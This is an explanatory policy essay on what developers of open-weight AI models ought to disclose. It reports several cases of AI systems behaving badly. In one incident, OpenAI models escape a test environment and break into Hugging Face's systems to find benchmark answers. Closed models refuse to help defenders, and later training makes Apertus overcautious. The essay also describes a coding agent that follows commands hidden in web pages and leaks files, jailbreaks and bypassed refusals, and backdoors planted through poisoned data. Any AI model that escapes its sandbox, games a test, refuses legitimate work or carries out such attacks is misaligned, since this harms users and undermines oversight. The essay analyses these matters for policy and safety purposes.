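A developer that publishes weights has to plan for people it will never identify. Tse and colleagues divide these people by what they can do with the model. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

- **Ordinary users** leave the weights as they are. They rely on ready-made software, published jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) and similar tools.
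- **Skilled developers** modify the model on a single machine with public tools. One common method, LoRA, trains a small add-on instead of all the weights and so needs much less computing power.
- **Professional teams** can fine-tune the whole model, edit it and build it into a larger system, such as an agent that carries out long tasks.
- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of the team that made the model.

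A professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and upload the result, which an ordinary user can then download as easily as the original. One successful modification is therefore enough to supply people who lack the skill to make their own. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards, and modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Jailbreaks for hosted models spread in much the same way, but the host can block them once they become known.

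The danger that one team will supply everyone else with a modified model is greatest for small models, because more people can run them. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. A modified copy of Kimi K3, at more than a terabyte, is too large to run on a home computer, whereas gpt-oss-20b runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory and gpt-oss-120b fits on a single specialised chip. Someone could still rent out access to a modified large model.

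These differences affect what a developer should disclose about its tests. Readers need to know whether the testers imitated a lone amateur or a funded laboratory to interpret a finding that a model gives attackers little help. Zhang found that developers often describe the assumed attacker vaguely or not at all. He proposes that they specify six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. They would fix this description before the evaluation, as medical researchers register trial plans in advance, so that they could not choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results. Readers could then judge whether the developer had tested against the attackers who concern them. The description would not show how well the tests predict what a modified copy of the model will do.

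### A flaw found after a million downloads

A worked example shows how much a warning could achieve. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a developer publishes a coding agent, and people download it 1,000,000 times, with each download becoming one copy in use. The developer then discovers that the agent obeys commands hidden in the web pages it reads, so that an attacker could make it hand over private files. The developer publishes a corrected version at once, and in each quarter 20% of the remaining old copies are replaced. After *n* quarters, the number of old copies still in use is

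1,000,000 × 0.8ⁿ

This leaves about 410,000 flawed copies after one year and 168,000 after two. If the replacements come at the end of each quarter, an average of 738,000 flawed copies are in use over the first year. A host that took two days to restore an older version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would have exposed its users to the flaw for less than one per cent as long on average.

How much a warning could have helped depends on when the developer learned of the flaw. If the developer knew before release, it could have told people at download not to give the agent access to passwords or private files. This could have protected some people before a corrected version existed. If the holders of 300,000 copies had followed the advice from the start, 700,000 copies would have been exposed on the day the developer published the correction, and about 287,000 a year later.

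If the developer did not know about the flaw, it could not have warned people when they downloaded the model. A notice added to the download page later would reach new visitors, but people would already have downloaded the million existing copies. The developer could reach more of those users if it had offered a mailing list or security feed from the beginning. The last column of the table assumes that such notices raise the replacement rate to 35% a quarter.

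| Time since the correction | Old copies in use, 20% replaced each quarter | Old copies in use, 35% replaced each quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 months | 800,000 | 650,000 |
| 6 months | 640,000 | 422,500 |
| 9 months | 512,000 | 274,625 |
| 12 months | 409,600 | 178,506 |

Better notices more than halve the number of flawed copies left after a year, but about 179,000 remain. Some people who have these copies may never see a notice, for instance because they use a derivative whose maker did not pass on the original documentation.

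The example is also fairly favourable to notices, because this flaw endangers the person who runs the agent and most holders would want to fix it. If the flaw were a willingness to write malware, some holders would keep the old version on purpose. If they had 50,000 of the copies, no notice, however clear or early, would reduce that number.

### Who can act on a disclosure

Disclosure can reduce harm even if it doesn't dissuade attackers, because other people can act on it. Critics of the fuller duty object that warnings bind only the well-meaning, and warnings do largely fail to restrain people who intend harm. Seger and colleagues likewise expect licences to matter little to anyone planning serious damage, and breaches are hard to track once a model is freely available.

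Downstream developers have the most immediate use for fuller disclosure. OpenAI tells them, for example, that gpt-oss is not intended for diagnosing or treating disease. They also need to know how their own changes may affect the model. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data is harmless, so a hospital or bank that adapts a model can make it less safe by accident. A developer who knows this can test the model again before using it. Tse and colleagues also want model cards to state whether a model reasons at length before it answers, whether safety monitoring covers that reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains.

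Defenders, such as security companies and maintainers of widely used software, cannot influence the release but can prepare for it. Moonshot's hacking results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, give them a rough idea of what attackers will soon be able to do with private copies of the model. Tse and colleagues argue that whether an open release raises overall risk depends partly on whether defences improve faster than dangerous abilities spread. By that reasoning, a few weeks' notice before the release would help defenders more than a longer report afterwards. Some details that help defenders would also help attackers, which is a reason to share certain findings with fewer people.

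Regulators can receive such details in confidence, but they too need them early, while they can still ask for more tests or a delay. After the weights are published, a regulator can punish the developer but cannot retrieve the weights. Seger and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to assess risks before release, report dangerous abilities they discover and give government auditors access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute ranks audits with full access to the model and the removal of dangerous material from training data as the two most important measures for open releases. Full access matters because auditors who see only a model's answers cannot assess what modifying it would do.

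Insurers could make disclosure a commercial requirement. An insurer covering a company's losses from its AI products needs to know how the underlying model fails and which safeguards the company has added. It could charge more, or refuse cover, if the developer had published too little for it to judge the risk. Liability law might give developers a similar incentive. Seger and colleagues note that developers who could face claims for foreseeable harm have good reason to show that they took due care, for example by assessing risks thoroughly. Neither pressure would affect a criminal who runs a private copy without insurance.

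Many other people will not act on a disclosure. Attackers will ignore it, and so will people who prefer a version without safeguards. Someone who uses the model through an app may never learn which model it is, let alone find its model card. Fuller disclosure should therefore do most to reduce accidents and careless deployment. It helps against deliberate misuse only indirectly, by giving defenders and regulators time to respond.

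### What fuller disclosure would contain

These audiences need more than a list of scores. Casper and colleagues call for developers to be open about their research, evaluations and risk management methods as well as the weights, and to use standard forms of documentation. Methods matter because a downstream developer who changes the model can no longer rely on the original result. Others can repeat a test on the modified version if the original developer has published it or described it in enough detail, but not if the developer has only said that the original model was low-risk.

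The UK AI Security Institute has drawn up an example checklist of questions with which a developer could summarise how it managed the risks of an open release. Taken together, the proposals would have a developer publish, at or before release:

- the dangerous abilities it tested for, before and after deliberate modification, and those it did not test for;
- the kind of attacker it had in mind;
- which safeguards are part of the weights and which the user has to supply;
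- the doubts its own testers raised;
- a way to report problems and receive corrections.

Most of these disclosures would also be useful for a hosted model. The case for asking more of an open release is that an omission can do more harm. OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o without a specific test for sycophancy and withdrew it within a week, but a similar omission in an open release could leave flawed copies in use for years.

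The case for fuller disclosure is weaker where a release adds little risk. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, and how well the available safeguards will work. They also warn against "safety washing", in which developers present their work as safer than it is. Developers could easily use a long risk report to do this.

For the most dangerous models, the same premises may support more than a duty to disclose. If nobody can recall the copies and the worst users ignore every warning, a developer who finds a grave risk has a reason not to publish the weights at all. Seger and colleagues accept this and expect some highly capable models to be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They want developers to use the risk assessment when deciding whether to release a model, as well as when writing its model card.

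## The view that open weights already provide transparency

Defenders of open models accept that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, but argue that publication already gives the public something better than a report, because anyone can examine the model itself. They believe extra paperwork would penalise openness and push some developers to keep their models closed. Most of them have written against bans and restrictions, so they say more about the value of openness than about what a model card should contain.

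### Openness as a safety measure

Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics hosted the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety in San Francisco in November 2024. More than 45 specialists attended, according to Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety*. The institute wrote in its announcement that many researchers, policymakers and companies see openness "as a benefit to safety, rather than a risk". Mozilla describes a community that wants many groups, in many languages and cultures, to build and check safety tools. But the institute also counts clear documentation of datasets and models among the safety tools this community has built, so the organisers did not treat weights as a replacement for documentation.

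The technology industry made its case on 24 July 2026 in an open letter about US policy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI had signed, although they offer mostly closed models, and that Anthropic had not.

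The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that closed models also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With an open model, many independent teams can find and repair weaknesses. The signatories ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to fund shared datasets and evaluation tools. The letter does not discuss disclosure duties, so it supports lighter ones only if heavy duties would act as a restriction or if outside testing makes the developer's own account unnecessary.

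Three days later NVIDIA and other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. Its founding statement, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and relies heavily on an incident at Hugging Face. *Open weights, open questions*, a trade-press account by ComplexDiscovery, reports that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for benchmark answers. Leading American closed models refused to process the evidence because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

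The incident is good evidence that defenders need models no supplier can restrict. It is weaker evidence about transparency, since Hugging Face used GLM as a tool and had no need to study its weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter on the day the Alliance launched. According to ComplexDiscovery, he denied ever seeking a ban on open weights but rejected the claim that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers. He wants safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Both sides have money at stake. NVIDIA sells the chips people use to run downloaded models, Meta and Mistral publish open-weight models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

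### Who bears the paperwork

EU lawmakers accepted part of this argument when they exempted many open-source models from some documentation duties. *Recital 102* of the AI Act, on ai-act-law.eu, treats these models as already transparent and says they could support research, innovation and growth. Supporters of open models had pressed for this during the negotiations. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a position paper hosted by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argued that open access lets academics, regulators and the public examine a system's capabilities and shortcomings.

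That paper discussed sharing datasets as well as models, but developers can qualify for the exemption without publishing their data. Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards* criticised the Act's definition for omitting data.

The recitals also favour developers who earn nothing from a release. *Recital 103* (ai-act-law.eu) distinguishes free components from those that someone sells or makes money from through paid support. For open tools and components other than general-purpose models, *Recital 89* (European Commission site) only encourages developers to publish model cards and similar documents.

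Small groups reasonably complain that fixed costs weigh more heavily on them. Suppose a full set of documents takes one person six months to prepare. That is 0.025% of a year's work for a company with 2,000 staff, but 5% for a university group of ten. The company can also pass the cost on to its customers, which the university group can't do because it has nothing to sell.

Openness can also create legal risk. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can search published training data for copyrighted or personal material. It is harder to prove what a developer used if the data is secret. The most open developers therefore give evidence to people who might sue them, and some now publish less of their data. A duty to disclose training data in detail could punish the developers who already disclose the most unless it accounts for this risk.

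The argument about concentration follows from these costs. If a duty applies to publishing weights but not to hosting, a developer can avoid it by keeping the model closed. Users could then no longer run the model themselves, and they would lose the competition among hosts that tends to keep prices down. This is a serious objection to duties that single out open release, as some safety researchers propose. It is much weaker against California's SB 53, which treats open and hosted models alike, or the EU AI Act, where a suitable open licence reduces the paperwork. The complaint about fixed costs is also weak for the largest models, because a developer who can pay to train one can afford to describe it.

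### What people can learn from weights

Access to weights does let outsiders rerun a public benchmark, as Amazon did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and know that the result applies to the exact files they will use. A report on a hosted model cannot give them that assurance. Zingg and colleagues note that the host of a closed model could serve a different model from the one it advertised, or change it later. A person who downloads a model can also compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the files, and compare it with the developer's to check that nobody has swapped them.

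Researchers can also study the model's internal workings. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers inside a running model to predict something about its output. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes several probes for Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions. One detects endless repetition before it appears in the text. Another detects hallucinations, or invented facts. It failed at first because some internal values grew about a hundredfold towards the model's deeper layers. After the researchers corrected for this, the probe scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their diagnosis gave the developers a reason to revisit part of the training method.

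Much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of closed models also comes from experiments on open ones. Users of open models can repair some faults themselves, for instance by fine-tuning a model on a language it handles badly or editing an outdated fact. Security flaws are harder to repair. Zingg and colleagues report that quick fixes often fail to remove a vulnerability and sometimes only make it harder to find.

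Weights reveal very little about the training data. Researchers have methods for testing whether a text was in the training set, but these generally work poorly on large general models. A user who sees a high benchmark score therefore can't tell whether the answers were in the training data. EU lawmakers recognised this limit in Recital 104 of the EU AI Act, so they kept the training summary compulsory for open-source models.

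The weights also do not contain a record of the developer's tests, the failures it saw or its reasons for releasing the model. Outsiders may find a failure the developer already knew about, but finding it will take time and money, and other people will be using the model in the meantime.

| What a user may want to know | What the weights offer | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the model do on a public test? | Anyone can rerun the test | Training data, to see whether the test was in it |
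| How easily can someone get past its refusals? | Anyone can try, given skill and computing power | The developer's own attempts |
| Why does it make a certain kind of error? | Probes sometimes give a partial answer | Earlier versions from the same training run |
| What was it trained on? | Very little | The data, or a good summary |
| Does it contain hidden harmful behaviour? | Detectors find some cases | Data and code, though these may not settle it |
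| Which tests did the developer run or skip? | Nothing | The developer's records |
| Why did the developer think release was safe? | Nothing | The developer's reasons |

Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance seem to recognise the gap in practice. In August 2026 they proposed a scheme for sharing information on AI security incidents, information that nobody could obtain by downloading a model. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* explains that the scheme would collect reports of incidents and near misses in confidence, inform the people affected and publish lessons from the incidents.

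### The comparison with open-source software

Supporters of open weights often cite the history of open-source software. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, argues in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that open-source software became essential because people could inspect it and fix its flaws, and that transparency has repeatedly proved safer than secrecy. It adds that "openness alone does not guarantee trust" and that AI still needs testing, safeguards and human oversight.

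Zingg and colleagues argue that the comparison fails even when a developer publishes the weights, all the training data and all the code. Programmers write source code for other people to read, and a compiler turns it into the program that runs. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the code again under controlled conditions and compare the result with the distributed program bit by bit. If the two match, users know that their program came from the code that reviewers read.

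No such check exists for a large language model. Training the same model twice on the same data normally produces different weights, so a mismatch would not show that the developer had lied. Retraining would also be expensive. Based on figures from Xu and colleagues, pretraining the first generation of Apertus took about 9 million chip-hours, and the logged training runs for version 1.5 added about 2 million. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, repeating all of this would cost around $22 million.

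Even if users could confirm that the weights came from the published data, they would still have to worry about what the data contains. A few poisoned documents among billions can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a certain trigger. The data is far too large for anyone to read closely, and researchers have shown that a developer can encrypt the hidden behaviour until the trigger arrives. In theory, some backdoors are undetectable even to someone with full access to the weights. If someone did find a backdoor, the developer could plausibly blame a stranger for planting the text on the web.

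Zingg and colleagues conclude that users of a fully open model still have to place significant trust in its developer. They also doubt that openness alone keeps developers honest, since a small chance of getting caught is a weak deterrent. Their argument doesn't depend on open-source software being free of flaws. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used open-source encryption code, went unnoticed for about two years, and Zingg and colleagues cite research that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities. But once someone finds such a flaw in software, programmers can usually see which lines cause it and change them.

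### What full openness still makes possible

The best reply is that open models should be compared with closed models rather than with software, because someone who needs a language model has to choose between the two. The user of a closed model must trust the developer about the training, the data and even which model is answering on a given day. A dishonest developer would find it harder to hide a backdoor in a fully open model, because people can inspect the data, code and weights as well as run every test they could run on a closed model.

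Outsiders can also make partial checks. They can search the data for benchmark questions and review the training code, much of which is ordinary software that benefits from having many reviewers. They may also be able to repeat one stage of training and see whether they get a similar result. The first stage of extending the smaller Apertus model to longer texts took six hours on about 1,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, a university could repeat it for roughly $12,000 if the model version it started from is public.

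Most faults are mistakes rather than sabotage, and open data is more useful for finding mistakes. Xu and colleagues found that some captions in a public image dataset contained fragments of the instructions given to the model that wrote them. Apertus occasionally repeated those instructions during development. Someone with only the weights would have seen odd captions, but with access to the data they could have found the cause.

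Attested training may eventually close more of the gap. The developer trains the model inside a protected part of the hardware, which produces a signed record of the code, the data and the resulting weights. Users compare this record with the published files, so they have to trust the chip maker instead of the developer. The public can make the full comparison only if all the files are open, which gives open developers an advantage over closed ones. The record would prove which data the developer used, but not that the data was harmless. So far researchers have made attested training work only for small models and for fine-tuning.

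The reply shows that each additional part a developer publishes leaves users with less to take on trust. But it depends on developers publishing data, code and intermediate versions, which are all disclosures beyond the weights. It is a good argument for requiring less paperwork from developers who publish nearly everything. It is a much weaker argument when a developer publishes only the weights and a short model card, as the makers of most leading open-weight models do.

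### Apertus 1.5

Apertus 1.5, released in 2026, shows what a much fuller release contains. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre lead the project. It has two main models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which accept text, images and sound and answer in text. According to Xu and colleagues, the team published:

- the final weights and major intermediate versions, under a permissive licence;
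- a list of all the training datasets, with versions and licences;
- the code for preparing data, training and evaluation;
- a charter of the principles that guide the models' behaviour;
- a training summary on the EU's template, and a document on transparency and copyright based on the EU's Code of Practice.

The larger model took an estimated 7 × 10^24 or so operations to train, by the usual method of estimation, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The team published the Code of Practice document voluntarily and does not claim that either EU document fulfils a legal duty. People who download the models must agree to an acceptable use policy, and this step also lets the team send them updates.

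The technical report openly documents the models' failures. On short factual questions, the smaller model hallucinates about 72% of the time and the larger one about 60%. In one test, the smaller model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5% when testers used human-written jailbreaks. Later training also made the models overcautious. On a set of requests that merely resemble harmful ones, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5%, although some of those requests were reasonable to refuse.

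Given time, outsiders could have measured all of this from the weights, but they could not have learned why the larger model does worse than the smaller one on several image and sound tests. Xu and colleagues explain that they stopped training the larger model before it had used all the planned data because they needed the computers for their next model, and that an inherited training setting probably also hurt its performance.

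Fifteen outside organisations, with about 50 engineers and experts, also examined the weights a month before the release. One of them, OnPrem.ai, found that the larger model could call an external tool and then invent the tool's answer. It traced the fault to a configuration error, which the team corrected in time. This supports the claim that outsiders with access to the weights find faults that developers miss. But these testers had early access by arrangement, which the developer of a closed model could also offer.

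Even this team kept some safety evidence private. It tested versions of the models with the refusals removed and gave access to outside evaluators, including a federal laboratory that specialises in chemical and biological threats. The report summarises the results but omits the detailed criteria, which could help people with harmful aims. The full review, which informed the decision to release, is available only on request.

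Newer Apertus models sometimes claim that another company made them, especially in less common languages, and the published data has not explained why. The first generation did not do this. The team checked the data from the later stages of training and found nothing that would teach the models another identity. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models picked up the trait from text written by other models, even though the text shows no visible sign of it. A bank or public office that plans to use Apertus in one of those languages can learn about the problem from the report, but would not have found it by inspecting the training data.

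Apertus is also relevant to the complaint about paperwork. The list of limitations in its report takes up less than two pages and draws mostly on tests and observations that the team needed for its own work, so a much smaller group could write one too. A university group of ten could not match the overall scale of the documentation, since Apertus had dozens of contributors and an allocation of 9 million chip-hours on a public supercomputer.

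## The view that duties should follow the risk a release adds

An open release may put a dangerous ability into private hands for the first time, or it may just add another mediocre model to the many already available. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, points to large differences in capability and risk even among the ten most downloaded and argues against treating all open-weight models alike. Some researchers and officials would therefore base a developer's duties on marginal risk, the risk a release adds, instead of on openness. A developer would owe a short comparison with existing models if its model adds little to what people can already do, and a full risk assessment if it adds a lot.

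### How to assess marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, limit marginal risk to intentional misuse and measure it against closed models as well as older technologies such as web search. Several of the 25 contributors worked for companies that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub. They adapted their method from threat modelling in computer security, and it has six steps:

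1. Name the threat, the likely attackers, their resources and how they would use the model.
2. Estimate how serious the threat is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains after those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

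One of the two examples Kapoor and colleagues worked through was sexual images of real people made without their consent. This was already a serious problem. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models still made the problem much worse, because people could fine-tune them on pictures of a particular person and pass the result to others who had no technical skill. The developer of a closed model can block such requests. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable. They saw no realistic way to stop the spread of open image models, since many run on a laptop or phone, so they suggested acting against the fine-tuned versions and the distribution of the images.

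Their other example was the automated search for software flaws, where they judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails. Defenders could use the same AI models to find flaws and fix them first. Keeping a model closed would also help only a little, because its host can't easily tell attackers looking for flaws from defenders doing the same. But they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

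Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks. They considered those studies insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. Much of the disagreement arose because researchers covered different steps. For example, one study might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses, while critics reply that the same information is on the internet, and both can be right.

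Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or the drawbacks of keeping the model closed, and it can't cover threats that nobody has thought of. It also covers only deliberate misuse. It would leave out a flaw that makes a coding agent leak its user's files, although such accidents are among the harms that disclosure can best prevent.

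### The NTIA report and what has changed since

The US government took a similar approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce. President Biden's executive order on AI had asked for a study of powerful models with public weights. NTIA considered restricting them, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. In the chapter *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, it advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time" but to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting certain classes of model.

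NTIA's recommendation supported openness but left room for compulsory disclosure. According to the summary in the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the government was to encourage standards and, if appropriate, compel audits and disclosures for powerful models, whether or not their weights were public. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA as saying that measuring the marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even with perfect forecasts of what models could do. NTIA also acknowledged that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future releases.

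Both documents are more than two years old, and the policy that produced the NTIA report has largely ended. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The voluntary federal review that began in 2026 reportedly leaves out American open-weight models, so it does not collect the evidence NTIA wanted about them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, does some monitoring. In 2026 it assessed the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and concluded that the model was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

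The models have changed even more. Kapoor and colleagues were writing about systems such as Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion. They cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models would help, but the companies could no longer rely on the reassuring findings from 2024.

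The low estimate for hacking looks even less reliable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Writing an attack for a known flaw is a different task from finding an unknown one, and Kapoor and colleagues warned against treating such threats as one. But the experiment shows a case where an attacker with a private copy of the model could act before users had installed the fix.

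In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reads the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep strong hacking abilities away from criminals. Uren agrees, citing the progress of open-weight models.

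### What a developer would disclose

Under this view, the most important part of the disclosure is a comparison. For each serious threat, the developer would compare the new model with:

- the best open-weight models already available, to show what attackers could already do in private;
- the best closed models, to show what they could so far do only under a host's monitoring;
- ordinary tools such as web search, fuzzers or photo editors, to show what they could do without advanced AI.

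The comparison should consider the model as an attacker could modify it. OpenAI tested maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss before release. Kapoor and colleagues also want developers to explain which safety practices they followed and which they leave to downstream developers, because nobody has settled who is responsible for what.

How much risk a release seems to add depends on which model it is compared with. In Moonshot's hacking results, Kimi K3.1 Pro did slightly worse than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so by that measure it gave attackers nothing new. But it solved 81% of the tasks, while Moonshot's previous model solved 33%. Both comparisons are accurate, but a developer who could publish only one would be tempted to choose the comparison with DeepSeek.

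A reader would also need to know how the best closed models do on the same tasks and how long the tasks take a skilled person with ordinary tools. Even then, a test score measures risk only indirectly. A rise from 33% to 81% does not mean that successful attacks will more than double, because attackers also need targets, time and a way to profit.

This approach addresses part of the complaint about paperwork. A university group whose model does worse than older open-weight models on public tests of dangerous skills could show this on a single page. But a developer has to do some testing before it can claim that its model adds little risk, and it has an interest in the result. An outside body such as CAISI could check the claim after an open release, but by then it would be too late to prevent the release.

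Current laws mostly use training compute instead, which is easier to measure but doesn't account for what other models can already do. Compute thresholds can also miss models that add risk. The image models that people use to make sexual images of real people need far less compute than the thresholds in EU or Californian law. Kapoor and colleagues' reasoning implies that the developers of these image models should disclose more than the developers of many much larger language models.

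### The lag in hacking ability

If open-weight models gain a capability months after closed ones, defenders with access to the closed models have those months to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for hacking in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models on two kinds of test.

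One test had 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. A technically trained person with little security experience could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight call for at least a decade of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

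The other test was an attack on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI estimates. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. Based on both tests, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months. It had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

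A cheap model can also add risk even if it can do nothing new, because attackers can run it against many more targets for the same money. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

Safeguards made little difference. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar result from the non-profit SaferAI, which found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given.

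On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months, using its own index of hacking ability and GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The two organisations used different tests and models, so this estimate doesn't show that the lag grew after July. It suggests that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, where Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Neither hacking estimate includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published in November. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026.

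These tests measure ability under artificial conditions. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders responding to attacks and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real, well-protected networks would be harder to break into. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The tests also can't measure how many criminals use open-weight models, or how many already get similar help from a closed model whose safeguards they have bypassed. A six-month lag helps only defenders who have access to the better models and use the time.

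### Misuse that people have observed

The strongest evidence of actual harm concerns images. Casper and colleagues state that modified open models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, based partly on work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed. In a 2023 investigation, the charity counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be illegal under British law.

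Casper and colleagues also cite *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study by Hawkins and colleagues of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. Hawkins's team searched the descriptions of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models. They found almost 35,000 downloadable variants made to depict particular people, 96% of them women. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since November 2022. Making a variant took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

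Neither study measures the total harm. The charity looked at one forum and could not count images that people kept or shared privately. Hawkins and colleagues counted models and downloads, not the images people made. The figures also don't show how many images people would have made with older tools. There is still a good case that open models added to the harm, because each step is visible. People fine-tune an open model on someone's pictures, which a closed service could have refused to allow, and then publish the result. Others download these models by the million.

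The evidence about text models is thinner. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of dark-web advertisements for AI hacking tools but could not tell whether the products used open models. Casper and colleagues cite later research that found open-weight variants fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, in addition to the thousands with their safeguards disabled. The existence of such a model does not show that anyone has caused harm with it. Some people remove a model's safeguards so that it will write violent fiction or help them test their own security, and a criminal may find that the model is no more useful than a search engine.

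Researchers also can observe little of what people do with private copies. Bengio and colleagues write that harms from AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate images are well documented, but that there is limited systematic data on how common and severe they are. *Beyond the Binary* notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against taking this as evidence of safety. The lack of a known catastrophe is some evidence about the models people have had so far, but little evidence about a model with abilities that no earlier open release had.

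### Benefits

A fair comparison also has to include the benefits a release adds. Open weights let people with confidential data run a model on their own machines and fine-tune it for languages or tasks that large companies neglect. They also give users a version that no supplier can change or withdraw. AISI uses open-weight models for some of its own safety research, and the release of DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent researchers to study a model close to the best closed ones. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate a break-in after closed models had refused to help, which is a clear defensive benefit.

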